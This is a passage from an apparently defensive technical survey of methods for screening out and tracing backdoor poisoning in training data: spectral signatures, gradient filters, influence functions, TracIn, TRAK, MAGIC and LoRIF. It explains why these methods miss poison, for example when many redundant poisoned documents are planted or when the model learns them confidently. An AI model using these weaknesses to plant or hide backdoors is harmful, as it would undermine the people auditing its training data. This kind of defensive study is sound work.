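| NQ | 98–100%; 100% | 100%; about 95% | 8.3% | 0.6% |

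GraCeFul flags almost no clean examples when the data is poisoned, but it discards nearly half of WebQA when there is no poison. This happens because it always splits the data into two clusters and discards one, a weakness it shares with k-means. It also fails when most examples are poisoned, because it then discards the clean ones. GradSentry kept 100% recall at every poison rate from 1% to 90%, but its F1 score averaged only 82% at rates of 5% and below, which implies many false positives.

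These results are strong, but every attack added the same invitation to click on a malicious link to the end of a correct answer. The triggers ranged from rare words to a biblical style of writing, but a text search for repeated endings would probably have found the poisoned answers. The experiments do not show whether either filter would detect a clean-label attack. Both filters also come from the same laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which tested them on the same four datasets.

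### One poisoned document in a million

Researchers usually test screens on data in which 5% or 10% of the examples are poisoned, a far larger share than in the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues. The largest dataset in those experiments had 260 billion tokens, or 260 million documents assuming 1,000 tokens per document, and 250 of the documents were poisoned.

Suppose a screen has 99% recall and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean documents. That false positive rate is better than GradSentry's on two of the four clean datasets and close to its best. The screen would flag

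- 0.99 × 250 ≈ 248 poisoned documents, and
- 0.001 × 260 million = 260,000 clean ones.

Only 248 of the 260,248 documents the screen flags are poisoned, a precision of about 0.1%. With the same error rates, the screen would have a precision of 99% on data that was 10% poison. Precision is much lower here because there are about a million clean documents for every poisoned one.

A precision of 0.1% is still good enough for removal. Deleting everything the screen flags removes a thousandth of the corpus and leaves two or three poisoned documents, and even 100 were too few for the gibberish backdoor. The computation would also be feasible. GradSentry takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example on a 7-billion-parameter model, so 260 million examples would take 60 to 150 days on a single processor, or a few hours on a large cluster. Web documents would take more time because they are longer than quiz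 questions, and Zhao and colleagues have not tried the method on pretraining data.

A document on the list has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being poisoned, so the list is useless as evidence against a supplier. At one minute per document, a reviewer would need more than two years of full-time work to read the list, and might not recognize a poisoned document when reading it. To reach a precision of 50% at the same recall, the screen could wrongly flag only about one clean document in a million.

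The signal can also weaken as poisoned examples become rarer. The proof for spectral signatures requires a larger distance between the clean and poisoned averages as the poisoned fraction shrinks, from 11σ at 5% to about 2,500σ at one document in a million. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a screen might succeed with a smaller gap, but the proof gives little reason to expect it.

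### Odd data, blind thresholds and borrowed representations

A screen is more likely to flag clean documents if they belong to small, unusual groups. Any small group far from the average for its label leaves the same spectral signature as poison. Such a group could be photographs of an unusual dog breed or, in a text corpus, pages in a language with few speakers. A screen can't distinguish poison from these natural minorities without some assumption about how they differ. Deleting those pages might hardly affect a model's overall accuracy while making it noticeably worse for the people who speak that language.

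Tran and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem by merging cats and dogs into one label, "pets", and adding poisoned pictures of cars. The screen still removed every poisoned car, but cats and dogs are both large groups, and a small legitimate group would be a harder test. GradSentry wrongly flagged over 10% of the clean WebQA dataset, which the researchers attribute to WebQA's more varied examples.

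Whoever screens the data must also decide how much to remove without knowing how much of it is poisoned. If a label contains 250 poisoned images and a user of spectral signatures guesses that it contains 25, the algorithm removes about 38 images from that label and leaves at least 212 poisoned ones. GradSentry sets its threshold from the data, but this works only if there are enough poisoned examples to form a second peak. One document in a million would not form a visible peak, so the method would fall back on a fixed threshold of 0.7. The best threshold was about 0.70 for some models and about 0.80 for others, so the fixed value would be badly wrong for some of them.

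A defender also has to choose which layer to use without knowing which will work. When Zhao and colleagues computed the entropy from several middle layers instead of the output layer, the automatic threshold gave an F1 score of 18.18%, the same as flagging every example when 10% are poisoned. They could detect this failure because they knew which examples were poisoned. Pu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mellivora Capensis*, make a related criticism of defences that train a clean model on poisoned data. The effectiveness of these defences depends on the kind of attack and the amount of poison, and a defender usually knows neither. Some also need examples known to be clean.

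Finally, the model that supplies the representations may be poisoned. Spectral signatures and activation clustering depend on this, because they detect a trace that appears only after the model has started to learn the backdoor. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that they work best when the attack is strong. At 5% poison, the screen missed at most one image in every run where the attack success rate was above 95%, and the run where it missed 57 had the weakest attack. A developer also has to train a model on the poisoned data before screening, and train it again afterwards. This takes little compute for CIFAR-10 but could double the compute needed to pretrain a language model. It also lets the attacker's data shape the representations that the defender measures.

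The gradient filters avoid this first round of training because they use the model from before fine-tuning, but they depend on that model being clean. If an earlier supplier had planted the same backdoor, the model would assign the poisoned answers higher probability, and their gradients might look more like those of ordinary examples. Neither paper tests this case.

### What an observed query adds

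Once somebody has seen the backdoor at work, the search is much narrower. For an image classifier, the wrong label given to the query image shows which label the attacker was targeting. In the CIFAR-10 example, an investigator could then screen one label instead of ten and remove 375 images instead of 3,750. If the screen catches all 250 poisoned images, its precision rises from about 7% to 67% with the same method.

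For a language model, the query gives an investigator something to compare each document with. Suppose a second test, based on the query, also catches 99% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, both would flag about 245 poisoned and 260 clean documents, and precision would rise from 0.1% to almost 50%. Assuming independence is optimistic, because both tests might well flag a strange but clean document, but even a much weaker second test would shorten the list considerably.

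Some evidence suggests that a known bad output provides information that the training data alone do not. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) studied models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure computer code. They collected harmful answers from each model and scored the training examples by how closely their gradients matched those of the answers, a simple form of influence score. An insecure example outranked a closely matched secure one 86.5% of the time for one model but only 60.4% for another, compared with 50% by chance. The harmful answers were not about programming, so searching the training set for similar text would have been little help.

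When a text search for parts of the query fails, the investigator has to estimate how much each training example contributed to the output. Training data attribution tries to estimate this.

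## How training data attribution scores are computed

Nearly all attribution methods score each training example by approximating its leave-one-out effect, which is the change in the observed output when somebody removes the example and trains the model again. To express the output as a number, researchers usually take the loss on the query, which is low when the model finds the observed answer likely. If L_q(D) is this loss after training on the dataset D, the leave-one-out effect of example i is

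Δ_i = L_q(D without i) − L_q(D).

A positive value means that the observed answer would have been less likely without the example, so an investigator looks for large positive values.

Measuring Δ_i directly takes at least one training run per example. In practice it takes many more, because two runs on the same data can differ by chance, and these differences can easily hide the effect of one example. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of 50 of 1,024 short texts on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. For each of 50 random seeds, they trained one model on all the texts and 50 models with a different text missing from each, for a total of 2,550 models. Measuring all 1,024 effects this way would have taken 51,250 models.

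Removing a single poisoned example usually doesn't disable a backdoor. But it can change the loss slightly even when the model's answer stays the same, and an attribution method only has to rank the examples correctly.

### Influence functions

Influence functions replace the removal of an example with a derivative. Suppose each example has a weight in the training loss, normally 1. If training ended at a minimum of the loss, adding a little weight to example i moves the trained parameters in the direction −H⁻¹g_i. Here g_i is the gradient of the loss on that example, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the total training loss curves. Removing the example lowers its weight from 1 to 0, which moves the parameters by about +H⁻¹g_i and changes the query loss by about

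g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_i,

where g_q is the gradient of the loss on the query. The factor H⁻¹ accounts for the fact that the same push moves the parameters further in a direction where the loss is nearly flat than in one where it is steep. This could help with backdoors. In the toy model, clean examples leave the loss flat along the trigger weight v, so if there are few poisoned examples, H⁻¹ magnifies that direction.

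The derivation assumes that training ended at a minimum, that the loss curves upwards in every direction there, and that removing an example entirely has an effect proportional to that of removing a tiny part of it. Neural networks generally violate the first two assumptions. The Hessian is also far too large to write down, since for GPT-2 small it would have about 10^16 entries. Most methods therefore use the approximation

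H ≈ GᵀG + λI,

where each row of G is one training example's gradient, and the small constant λ, called damping, makes the matrix invertible. A method called EK-FAC approximates the curvature layer by layer from much smaller matrices.

Influence functions require the final model, the training data and the query. Most of the computation goes into calculating a gradient for every training example and approximating H. For GPT-2 small and 232,585 training texts, Li and colleagues needed 7 hours on one processor to prepare EK-FAC and another 20 hours to score a batch of 487 queries.

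### TracIn

TracIn follows the training run from the beginning. As Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, describe it, the ideal version would record how much the query loss falls at each training step that uses example i, and add up these falls. For a small step, the fall is roughly proportional to the dot product of two gradients, which gives

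TracIn(i) = Σ_t (η_t / b) g_i(θ_t) · g_q(θ_t),

where θ_t is the model at step t, η_t is the learning rate and b is the number of examples in a batch. Developers rarely keep the model from every step, so a practical variant, TracInCP, computes the product for every training example at each saved checkpoint.

The method computes one gradient per example at each checkpoint. It assumes that each training step is small and that the saved checkpoints are typical of the steps between them. It also assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each parameter.

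TracIn divides up the credit for the actual training run, so its scores are not quite estimates of the leave-one-out effect. It can credit each of 250 poisoned examples for the steps in which it helped, even if removing any one of them would change almost nothing. With only the final checkpoint, TracIn reduces to the dot product g_q · g_i. An influence function reduces to the same dot product if one ignores curvature by replacing H with the identity matrix.

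### An example with two weights

A linear model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its loss is half the squared error. The second feature, x₂, is the trigger. Both weights start at zero, and there are two training examples and a query:

- the clean example has input (1,0) and target +1;
- the poisoned example has input (1,1) and target −1;
- the query has input (1,1) and observed output −1.

The gradient of the loss is the prediction minus the target, multiplied by the input. All predictions are zero at the start, so the gradients are

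- clean: (0 − 1)·(1,0) = (−1,0);
- poisoned: (0 + 1)·(1,1) = (1,1);
- query: (0 + 1)·(1,1) = (1,1).

The dot product with the query is 1 + 1 = 2 for the poisoned example and −1 for the clean one, so the poisoned example ranks first. Training steps with a learning rate of 0.1 confirm this ranking. A step on the poisoned example lowers the query loss from 0.5 to 0.32, and a step on the clean example raises it from 0.5 to 0.605. Multiplying each dot product by the learning rate gives a predicted fall of 0.2 and a predicted rise of 0.1, close to the actual changes of 0.18 and 0.105.

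This model is small enough to retrain. When trained on both examples, it has weights (1,−2) and outputs −1 on the query, with a loss of 0. Without the poisoned example, it outputs +1 and the loss is 2. Without the clean example, small training steps from zero weights lead to (−½,−½), and the loss is again 0. The leave-one-out effects are therefore 2 for the poisoned example and 0 for the clean one. The dot products rank the examples in the same order, but they wrongly suggest that the clean example worked against the observed output.

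Accounting for curvature corrects this. The Hessian has rows (2,1) and (1,1), so H⁻¹g_q = (0,1), and the scores become 1 for the poisoned example and 0 for the clean one. Strictly, the influence formula does not apply here, because the starting weights are not at a minimum. Scores from later in training can also differ a lot, because gradients shrink as the model learns the examples. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this problem the low-loss penalty.

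### Learning scores from retrained models

Datamodels estimate scores from actual retraining, but on random subsets of the data instead of with one example missing. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, describe the procedure. One draws m random subsets D_1 to D_m, trains a model on each, and records an output f_j for the query, such as the log-probability of the observed answer. The scores τ are the numbers that minimize

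(1/m) Σ_j (Σ_{i in D_j} τ_i − f_j)² + λ Σ_i |τ_i|.

The first term makes the scores of the examples in each subset add up to roughly the output of the model trained on that subset. The second pushes the scores of unimportant examples to zero.

The main assumption is additivity, that a group's effect is the sum of its members' effects. Backdoors can violate it. Suppose 250 poisoned documents are enough to create a backdoor and the data contain 1,000. A random half of the data will contain about 500 of them, give or take 50, so nearly every retrained model will have the backdoor. The outputs then hardly vary with the number of poisoned documents, so the regression has little information for estimating their scores. Smaller subsets would help, but an investigator would not know how small to make them.

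Datamodels predict the results of retraining well, but Park and colleagues write that accurate scores may require training tens or even hundreds of thousands of models. They propose testing other methods with the same idea on a smaller scale. The tester trains perhaps a few hundred models on random subsets of the data and predicts each model's output by adding up the scores of the examples it trained on. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs is called the linear datamodeling score (LDS). It is 1 if the method puts all the retrained models in the right order and around 0 if its scores are useless.

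TRAK, Park and colleagues' own method, avoids most of the retraining by treating the network as a much simpler model. Near its trained parameters, a network's output changes almost linearly with small changes to those parameters. A classifier therefore behaves approximately like logistic regression in which each example's features are the gradient of the model's output on it. Statisticians already have a good approximation for the leave-one-out effect in logistic regression,

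x_qᵀ (XᵀRX)⁻¹ x_i (1 − p_i),

divided by a correction that is close to 1 when there are many more examples than features. Here x_q and x_i are the features of the query and the example, the rows of X are the features of all the examples, p_i is the probability the model gives to example i's label, and R is a diagonal matrix with entries p_i(1 − p_i). TRAK applies this approach to compressed gradients and averages the results over a handful of trained models. On a small image classifier and a small language model, it was about as accurate as datamodels and 100 to 1,000 times faster.

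*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the influence function exactly, without assuming that training ended at a minimum. It treats the entire training run as one calculation from the examples' weights to the query loss, and differentiates through all of it. The algorithm works backwards from the final model. At each step, it reloads the model's earlier state and the batch, calculates how the weights of the examples in the batch affected that update, and carries the remaining derivative back to the previous step.

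They then predicted what happened when they removed a random 1% of the training data. The LDS was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model that they fine-tuned on instructions. The best existing method reached about 0.25 on the classifier, and no existing method did better than guessing on Gemma.

The comparison somewhat favours MAGIC, because the older methods predict the average behaviour of models trained on the altered data, while Ilyas and Engstrom tested predictions for one specific model with its random choices held fixed. Their test is still more relevant to an investigator, who wants to know why a particular model gave a particular answer. A bigger limitation is that they removed examples at random. The LDS fell when they removed 20% of the data, because a derivative describes small changes best. Removing every poisoned example might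 also be a large change, even if there are only a few hundred, and they did not test that.

For each query, MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. That is reasonable for investigating one incident in a small model, but too much for a large pretraining run. The training run must also be exactly repeatable and "smooth", meaning that small changes in the examples' weights cause only small changes in the derivative. Standard training often isn't smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom can usually fix this by treating the model after a few hundred steps as the starting point, but the scores then leave out any effect the examples had during those early steps.

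*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) uses subsets of the training data without retraining any models. For each subset, it fits a small correction to the finished model's activations that improves the model's predictions on that subset. It then uses the correction's effect on the query as a substitute for retraining. In pretraining experiments with models of up to 1.38 billion parameters, STRIDE had a higher LDS than the methods it was compared with and was over 12 times faster.

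In their largest experiment, they scored 11.4 million examples using only 1,000 subsets, which can work only if very few examples matter for any one output. They estimate that the number of subsets needed is about k·log(n/k), where k is the number of influential examples and n is the size of the dataset. That is 617 subsets for k = 50 and almost 2,700 for 250 poisoned documents, so 1,000 subsets might not be enough to trace a backdoor planted with that many documents.

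### Comparing internal representations

The cheapest family compares what the model computes when it reads the query with what it computes when it reads each training example. A typical score is the cosine similarity

cos(h_q, h_i),

where h_q and h_i are the final layer's activations at the last token of the query and of the example. Some versions average the activations over all tokens. Another, called representer points, also multiplies the similarity by a factor that shrinks once the model has learned the example. Each training example requires one pass through the model and no gradient.

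These methods assume that if the model represents two texts similarly, training on one affects its behaviour on the other. The evidence for this is mixed. Li and colleagues found that a representation method scored all their queries in 0.15 seconds but had an LDS of only 0.01. It may still find texts on the same subject. One test in *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) measured how well methods found training examples that stated the same fact as a query. The representation method put 38% of them in its top 50, compared with 49% for a simple gradient comparison. Poisoned text like that in the *Winter Soldier* experiments would be much harder to find.

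### Making gradients small enough to store

Gradient methods become impractical for large models because each example's gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters. Storing the full gradients of 232,585 texts for GPT-2 small would take about 115 terabytes. Recomputing them for every query avoids storing them but takes hours even for this small model.

Random projection shortens the gradients. Multiplying them all by the same random matrix gives much shorter vectors whose dot products are, on average, about the same as before. In a language model, most layers are matrices, so the gradient G of a layer is also a matrix, and methods such as LoGRA shrink its rows and columns separately:

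M = P_outᵀ G P_in,

where P_out and P_in are two small random matrices. In the configuration that Reddy and colleagues used, M has 32 rows and 32 columns, or 1,024 numbers per layer.

LoRIF compresses M further by storing it as the product of two thin matrices. In the simplest case these are single columns u and v, with M ≈ uvᵀ, so the 1,024 numbers become 64. This works because a layer's gradient is a sum of such products, one for each token, and many of them are similar. LoRIF also simplifies the curvature by keeping it only in the directions where the training gradients are largest. It treats the loss as flat in the other directions but still keeps the gradients' components along them.

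Compression makes the scores noticeably worse. In one configuration for GPT-2 small, storing M as a single product uvᵀ cut storage from 2,298 to 16.6 gigabytes but lowered the LDS from 0.353 to 0.207. A single product captured only 30% to 38% of the squared size of the gradients in this model. Still, LoGRA needed 144 gigabytes to reach an LDS of 0.214, almost the same as LoRIF's with 16.6 gigabytes. EK-FAC, which recomputes uncompressed gradients, scored 0.394.

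These savings matter most to someone who expects many queries. LoRIF scored all 487 queries in 25.5 seconds after 48 minutes of preparation, compared with EK-FAC's 20 hours. An investigator with one serious incident might prefer to wait for the more accurate scores, or use compressed gradients to shortlist examples and recompute full gradients only for those.

Li and colleagues used LoRIF to process 2.2 million fine-tuning examples for a 7-billion-parameter model in about three days on one processor, and 3.8 million for a 70-billion-parameter model in about eight days on two. To reduce the computation required, they cut each example off after 1,024 tokens for the smaller model and 512 for the larger. The poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used averaged 1,680 tokens, so a cutoff like this could remove the trigger before LoRIF scores the document. Li and colleagues have not tried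 LoRIF on a full pretraining corpus.

Reddy and colleagues simplified LoRIF further by dropping the curvature correction and using gradients from only the last four blocks of layers. They could then process 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight processors. They argue that the correction is unnecessary for ranking examples, but this is doubtful as a general rule because curvature can change the order of the scores as well as their size. In Li and colleagues' tests with stored gradients of equal size, the LDS was 0.312 with curvature and 0.058 without it.

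### How well the scores predict retraining, and each other

A method with an LDS of 0.3 or 0.4 has captured some real information about the training data, but its predictions are far from reliable. Li and colleagues' direct leave-one-out experiment gave similar results, with correlations between predicted and measured effects of 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGRA.

The LDS also measures something slightly different from what an investigator needs. It depends on the scores of all the training examples, usually for ordinary queries, but an investigator needs the highest-scoring examples for one unusual query to be the right ones. A method could predict the effect of removing half the data fairly well and still fail to find 250 poisoned documents.

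Computing the LDS requires hundreds of training runs, so for large models researchers use the tail-patch score, which requires less computation. They train the finished model for one more step on the highest-ranked examples for a query and measure how much more likely the observed answer becomes. On GPT-2 small, gradient methods with a higher LDS also tended to have a higher tail-patch score. But the tail-patch score measures only how the examples affect the finished model. A harmless text could also score highly, even if it contributed little to the answer in the original run.

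Different methods often rank training examples quite differently. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned language models. Methods that used the same kind of information, such as gradients or shared words, agreed moderately, but rankings from gradients had almost no correlation with rankings from text embeddings. This pattern was similar across model sizes and families.

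Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two examples another method would rank higher. These predictions were fairly accurate among gradient methods, even for some pairs of methods whose rankings correlated weakly. They conclude that such methods agree about individual pairs of examples but not about the whole ranking. But the accuracy may not reflect agreement, because they fitted a separate predictor for each query, and it could only copy the first method's order or reverse it. Two methods with exactly opposite rankings would therefore count as perfectly predictable, yet an investigator using a reversed ranking would find the poisoned examples at the bottom.

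Kachler and colleagues illustrate how much the choice of method can matter. They hid 66 toxic examples among about 10,000 ordinary conversations and searched for them using other toxic examples as queries. This is easier than tracing a backdoor, because the queries visibly resemble the hidden examples. LESS, which compares gradients from small LoRA matrices, had an AUPRC of 0.66. A representation method scored 0.40 and a keyword search 0.29. DataInf, an influence function with an approximate curvature correction, scored only 0.15, although it did almost as well as LESS at finding matching facts. This suggests that a poor approximation of the curvature can be worse than none, and that success on one task is weak evidence of success on another.

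If two gradient methods identify the same training examples, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the methods share most of their assumptions. Agreement between a gradient method and one based on retraining would be more convincing.

### What to save during training

All the methods need the training data, but they differ in what else they require, and some of those requirements can't be met after an incident unless the developer planned for them. A developer who saved only the final model can still use influence functions, but not TracIn over the course of training, which needs earlier checkpoints. Saving enough to repeat the run exactly would make both TracIn and MAGIC possible, since replaying the run also recreates the missing checkpoints, but the developer would have to train the model again.

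| Method | What the developer must save during training | What the investigator computes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions, including LoRIF | The final model | A gradient for every example, and an approximation of the curvature |
| TracIn | Checkpoints and their learning rates; also the order of the examples, to credit only the steps that used each one | A gradient for every example at each checkpoint |
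| Datamodels | The training procedure and its settings | Thousands of models trained on random subsets |
| TRAK | The final model; also the training procedure, to train further models for averaging | Compressed gradients for every example in each model |
| MAGIC | The starting parameters, the order of the batches, the random seeds and the exact software settings | A backward pass through the whole training run for each query |
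| STRIDE | The final model | A small correction to the model's activations for each of about 1,000 subsets |
| Internal representations | The final model | One pass through the model for every example |

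## Why standard attribution scores miss poisoned examples

A training example can help cause a bad output and still rank low on an attribution method's list. With backdoors, this happens for two reasons. First, most gradient methods give low scores to examples that the model has learned well, and models tend to learn poisoned examples very well. Second, when many poisoned examples teach the same behaviour, removing one of them changes almost nothing, so each would score low even if an investigator could measure every leave-one-out effect exactly.

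### The low-loss penalty

The gradient of the loss on a training example is a product of two factors,

∂ℓ/∂θ = (∂ℓ/∂a) · (∂a/∂θ),

where ℓ is the loss, a is the model's output and θ stands for the parameters. The second factor describes how the parameters affect the output. The first describes how much the loss would change if the output moved, and it shrinks towards zero as the model gets the example right. In a classifier with two labels, its size is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the example's label. If p is 0.9999 for a poisoned example and 0.9 for an ordinary one, this factor is 1,000 times smaller for the poisoned example.

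Influence functions, TracIn and representer points all include this factor, which appears in TRAK's formula as 1 − p_i. Hammoudeh and Lowd argue that these methods therefore overlook examples with a low loss, however much those examples contributed. The methods are especially likely to overlook backdoor examples, because a trigger is a simple feature that predicts the attacker's answer almost perfectly. The model learns the trigger early and confidently, so the backdoor examples have a low loss, while many ordinary examples keep a higher loss because they are ambiguous or mislabelled.

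The two-weight model from the previous section can show the effect. Suppose the training data contain 199 copies of the clean example, which has input (1,0) and target +1, one mislabelled copy with target −1, and the poisoned example, which has input (1,1) and target −1. Near the end of training, the weights are (0.99, −1.97). The model outputs −0.98 on the poisoned example and on the query, which has the same input, and 0.99 on the mislabelled example. The gradients are

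- poisoned: (−0.98 + 1)·(1,1) = (0.02, 0.02);
- query: (−0.98 + 1)·(1,1) = (0.02, 0.02);
- mislabelled: (0.99 + 1)·(1,0) = (1.99, 0).

The dot product with the query is 0.0008 for the poisoned example and about 0.04 for the mislabelled one, roughly fifty times larger. But the mislabelled example did not cause the output, since a model retrained without it would still answer −1. At the start of training, when both weights were zero, the dot products were 2 for the poisoned example and 1 for the mislabelled one, so the ranking was correct.

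Dividing each dot product by the lengths of the two gradients gives the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 for the poisoned example and 0.71 for the mislabelled one, so the poisoned example again ranks higher.

### Frogs, airplanes and handwritten zeros

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested the standard attribution methods on a task they designed to be unrealistically easy. They added 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane" to 10,000 photographs of frogs and airplanes. A network trained on the photographs alone classified new zeros almost at random. When the planted zeros were included, the network always classified new zeros as airplanes, so the planted images were clearly responsible. The researchers trained 30 networks on the combined data and used each method to rank the training images by their influence on one new zero.

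None of the standard methods consistently ranked the planted images of zeros in the top five. Influence functions ranked frogs highest, although frogs have the opposite label. Influence functions and representer points use only the final model. They did up to ten times worse than TracIn and TracInCP, which also use checkpoints from earlier in training, when the loss on the zeros was still high. Normalising the gradients improved the AUPRC by up to 25 times, and every normalised method consistently ranked zeros in the top five.

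TracInCP also did better than TracIn, even though TracIn follows the actual training run more closely. During the third pass through the data, the median loss on the zeros varied by seven orders of magnitude. TracIn can therefore give two identical zeros very different scores if they were in batches processed at different times. TracInCP avoids this by scoring all examples at the same checkpoints.

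The best method was a normalised version of TracInCP, which the researchers call gradient aggregated similarity, or GAS:

GAS(i) = Σ_t (η_t / b) · g_i(θ_t)·g_q(θ_t) / (‖g_i(θ_t)‖ ‖g_q(θ_t)‖),

where the sum runs over the saved checkpoints. At a single checkpoint, dividing by the length of the query's gradient would not change the ranking. It matters in the sum, because otherwise a few checkpoints where the query's gradient was large could dominate the score.

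Another version normalises each layer separately. In tests with two backdoors, the network's first and last layers held 0.04% of its parameters but accounted for more than half of the length of the query's gradient. A cosine over the whole gradient would mostly compare those two layers and could miss a backdoor stored in other layers.

### What normalising throws away

An example with a larger gradient moves the model further. Normalising discards this difference in length and can promote examples that barely affected training. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) found this in *Under the Influence* when they traced facts that a small language model had learned from Wikipedia. About 22% of the sentences ranked in the top ten were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They blame the normalisation, which gives a single mention of a name more weight in a very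 short text. Web corpora contain many such fragments.

Normalising may also not be enough if an investigator has only the final model. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, compared methods on small classifiers of handwritten characters. The cosine of the final gradients was among the most stable scores across retraining runs with different random seeds, but among the worst at finding poisoned examples. TracInCP did best once they averaged its scores over several models.

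### When no single example matters

A small change to the two-weight model shows why an exact leave-one-out effect can be useless. Keep w₁ fixed at 1, replace the single poisoned example with m identical copies, and add the usual small penalty on large weights, here ½w₂². The best value of w₂ is then −2m/(m + 1), and the loss on the query is

2/(m + 1)².

With 250 copies the loss is 0.0000320 - 0.0000003 = 0.0000317, and with 249 it is 0.0000320. Each copy has a leave-one-out effect of about 0.00000025, and the 250 effects add up to about 0.00006. But the copies are together entirely responsible for the output, and removing all 250 raises the loss to 2. The summed leave-one-out effects are about 1/30,000 of that increase.

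*Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) defines the excess as joint influence,

J(S) = Δ_S − Σ_{i in S} Δ_i,

where Δ_S is the effect of removing the whole set S and Δ_i is the effect of removing only example i. Here J is almost exactly 2. Real backdoors are less tidy, but the gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues also needed only part of a large planted set, so it should behave similarly.

The randomness of training can easily hide effects this small. K and Søgaard measured leave-one-out effects in classifiers trained on about 1,000 images or fewer, then repeated the measurements with different starting weights. The two sets of results had a correlation of 0.04 on one dataset and 0.01 on the other. They argue that this makes leave-one-out effects a poor standard for judging attribution methods, and suggest instead testing whether a method finds planted poison.

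Averaging over many training runs reduces the noise, but as the poison becomes more redundant, each example has a smaller effect and an investigator would have to average over more models. A better approximation of the leave-one-out effect would not help, because the effect itself is close to zero.

The group effect also worsens the low-loss penalty. Training on each copy of the poisoned example lowers the loss on the others, so all their gradients shrink. In the example above, the gradient with respect to w₂ on a poisoned example is 2/(m + 1) with m copies, so it falls from 1 with a single copy to 0.008 with 250. An attacker who plants more examples than necessary makes each of them harder to find with these methods.

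### Scoring a whole group

To score a group of examples, a method has to estimate the effect of removing all of them at once. The simplest estimate is the sum of their individual scores. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found that this sum correlated well with the actual effect on a range of real datasets, even where it badly misestimated the effect's size. That could be enough to compare two suppliers of data, for example. But their analysis shows that the correlation depends on properties of the data and need not hold in general.

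It tends to fail when the examples in a group resemble one another, as poisoned examples often do. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, deliberately built groups of similar examples, removed them and retrained. Across six combinations of dataset and small model, the correlation between the summed influence scores and the measured effects ranged from strong to almost zero. They improved it by up to 0.67 with a correction for interactions. If removing the group S shifts the parameters by δ, their estimate of the change in the query loss is

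g_q·δ + ½ δᵀ H_q δ,

where H_q is the curvature of the query loss. The first term is the usual sum. The second contains a contribution from every pair of examples in the group, and is larger when they push the model in similar directions.

The correction still uses influence functions to estimate δ, and for a redundant group that estimate can be far too small. In the example with 250 copies, the estimated shift is 0.008 and the true shift is 1.99, so even the corrected estimate of the change in loss is only 0.0001 instead of 2. The estimated shift is too small because every copy adds to the curvature along w₂. The curvature is 251 with the poison present and 1 without it, but influence functions use 251 to predict the effect of removing the poison.

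A Newton step fixes this by recalculating the curvature without the group:

δ = (H without S)⁻¹ Σ_{i in S} g_i.

In the example, a Newton step gives exactly the right shift. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, also found Newton steps accurate in logistic regression, where ordinary influence functions usually underestimated the effect of removing data. But a Newton step requires a new matrix inversion for every group, so they propose a method that needs less computation. It adjusts the curvature for the removal of each example separately and then adds up the results.

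This method works well when the examples in the group overlap little. It was much more accurate than ordinary influence functions in tests that removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data, and in a test that planted a single mislabelled photograph of a car. It would hardly help with 250 identical examples, since removing one copy lowers the curvature only from 251 to 250. The proof also covers the removal of only a limited number of overlapping examples.

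Even with an accurate group score, the investigator must decide which groups to test. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) describes an adaptive search that removes the highest-scoring example, refits the model, recalculates the scores and repeats. This captures interactions that a single ranking misses. However, finding 250 poisoned documents this way would take at least 250 refits, and the first choices would be the least reliable, because each poisoned document has almost no effect of its own at that stage. Grouping the data first, as Shan and colleagues do, reduces the number of candidates.

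Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, avoid retraining. They use a simplified statistical model of the network to estimate how much less certain its output on the query would be if a set of examples were missing, and they build up the set one example at a time. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with 50 backdoored images in each of the ten classes and a different trigger for each class. The figures show the share of the 50 relevant images that each method placed in its top 50, using only the final model:

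| Method | Relevant poisoned images found |
|---|---|
| Random ranking | 1.1% |
| TRAK | 0.9% |
| Dot product of gradients | 1.0% |
| Influence function with EK-FAC | 5.8% |
| Similarity of internal representations | 98.5% |
| Tailor and colleagues' group score | 100% |

In this experiment, the group score may have succeeded more because it avoids the low-loss penalty than because it treats images as a group, although the researchers did not test the two effects separately. The representation method did almost as well by scoring each image separately, and neither method uses the gradient of the loss. The group score uses gradients of the model's output, which don't shrink as the model learns an example.

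### Do influence functions work in deep networks at all?

Researchers also disagree about whether influence functions are reliable on ordinary data. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found the estimates fairly accurate in small, shallow image networks but often wrong in deep and wide ones. Accuracy also depended on the architecture, how strongly training penalised large weights and which test images they chose. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the estimates were highly imprecise.

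Li, Zhao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) for 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral fine-tuned with LoRA. In one test, they planted backdoors and checked whether the top-ranked training example had the same trigger as the query. With one trigger in the data, the influence methods were right 72–82% of the time. This fell to 31–52% with three triggers and 16–43% with five, while a comparison of internal representations was right at least 95% of the time. But the queries contained the same trigger phrases as the poisoned examples, which makes the task easier for a method that looks for similar texts.

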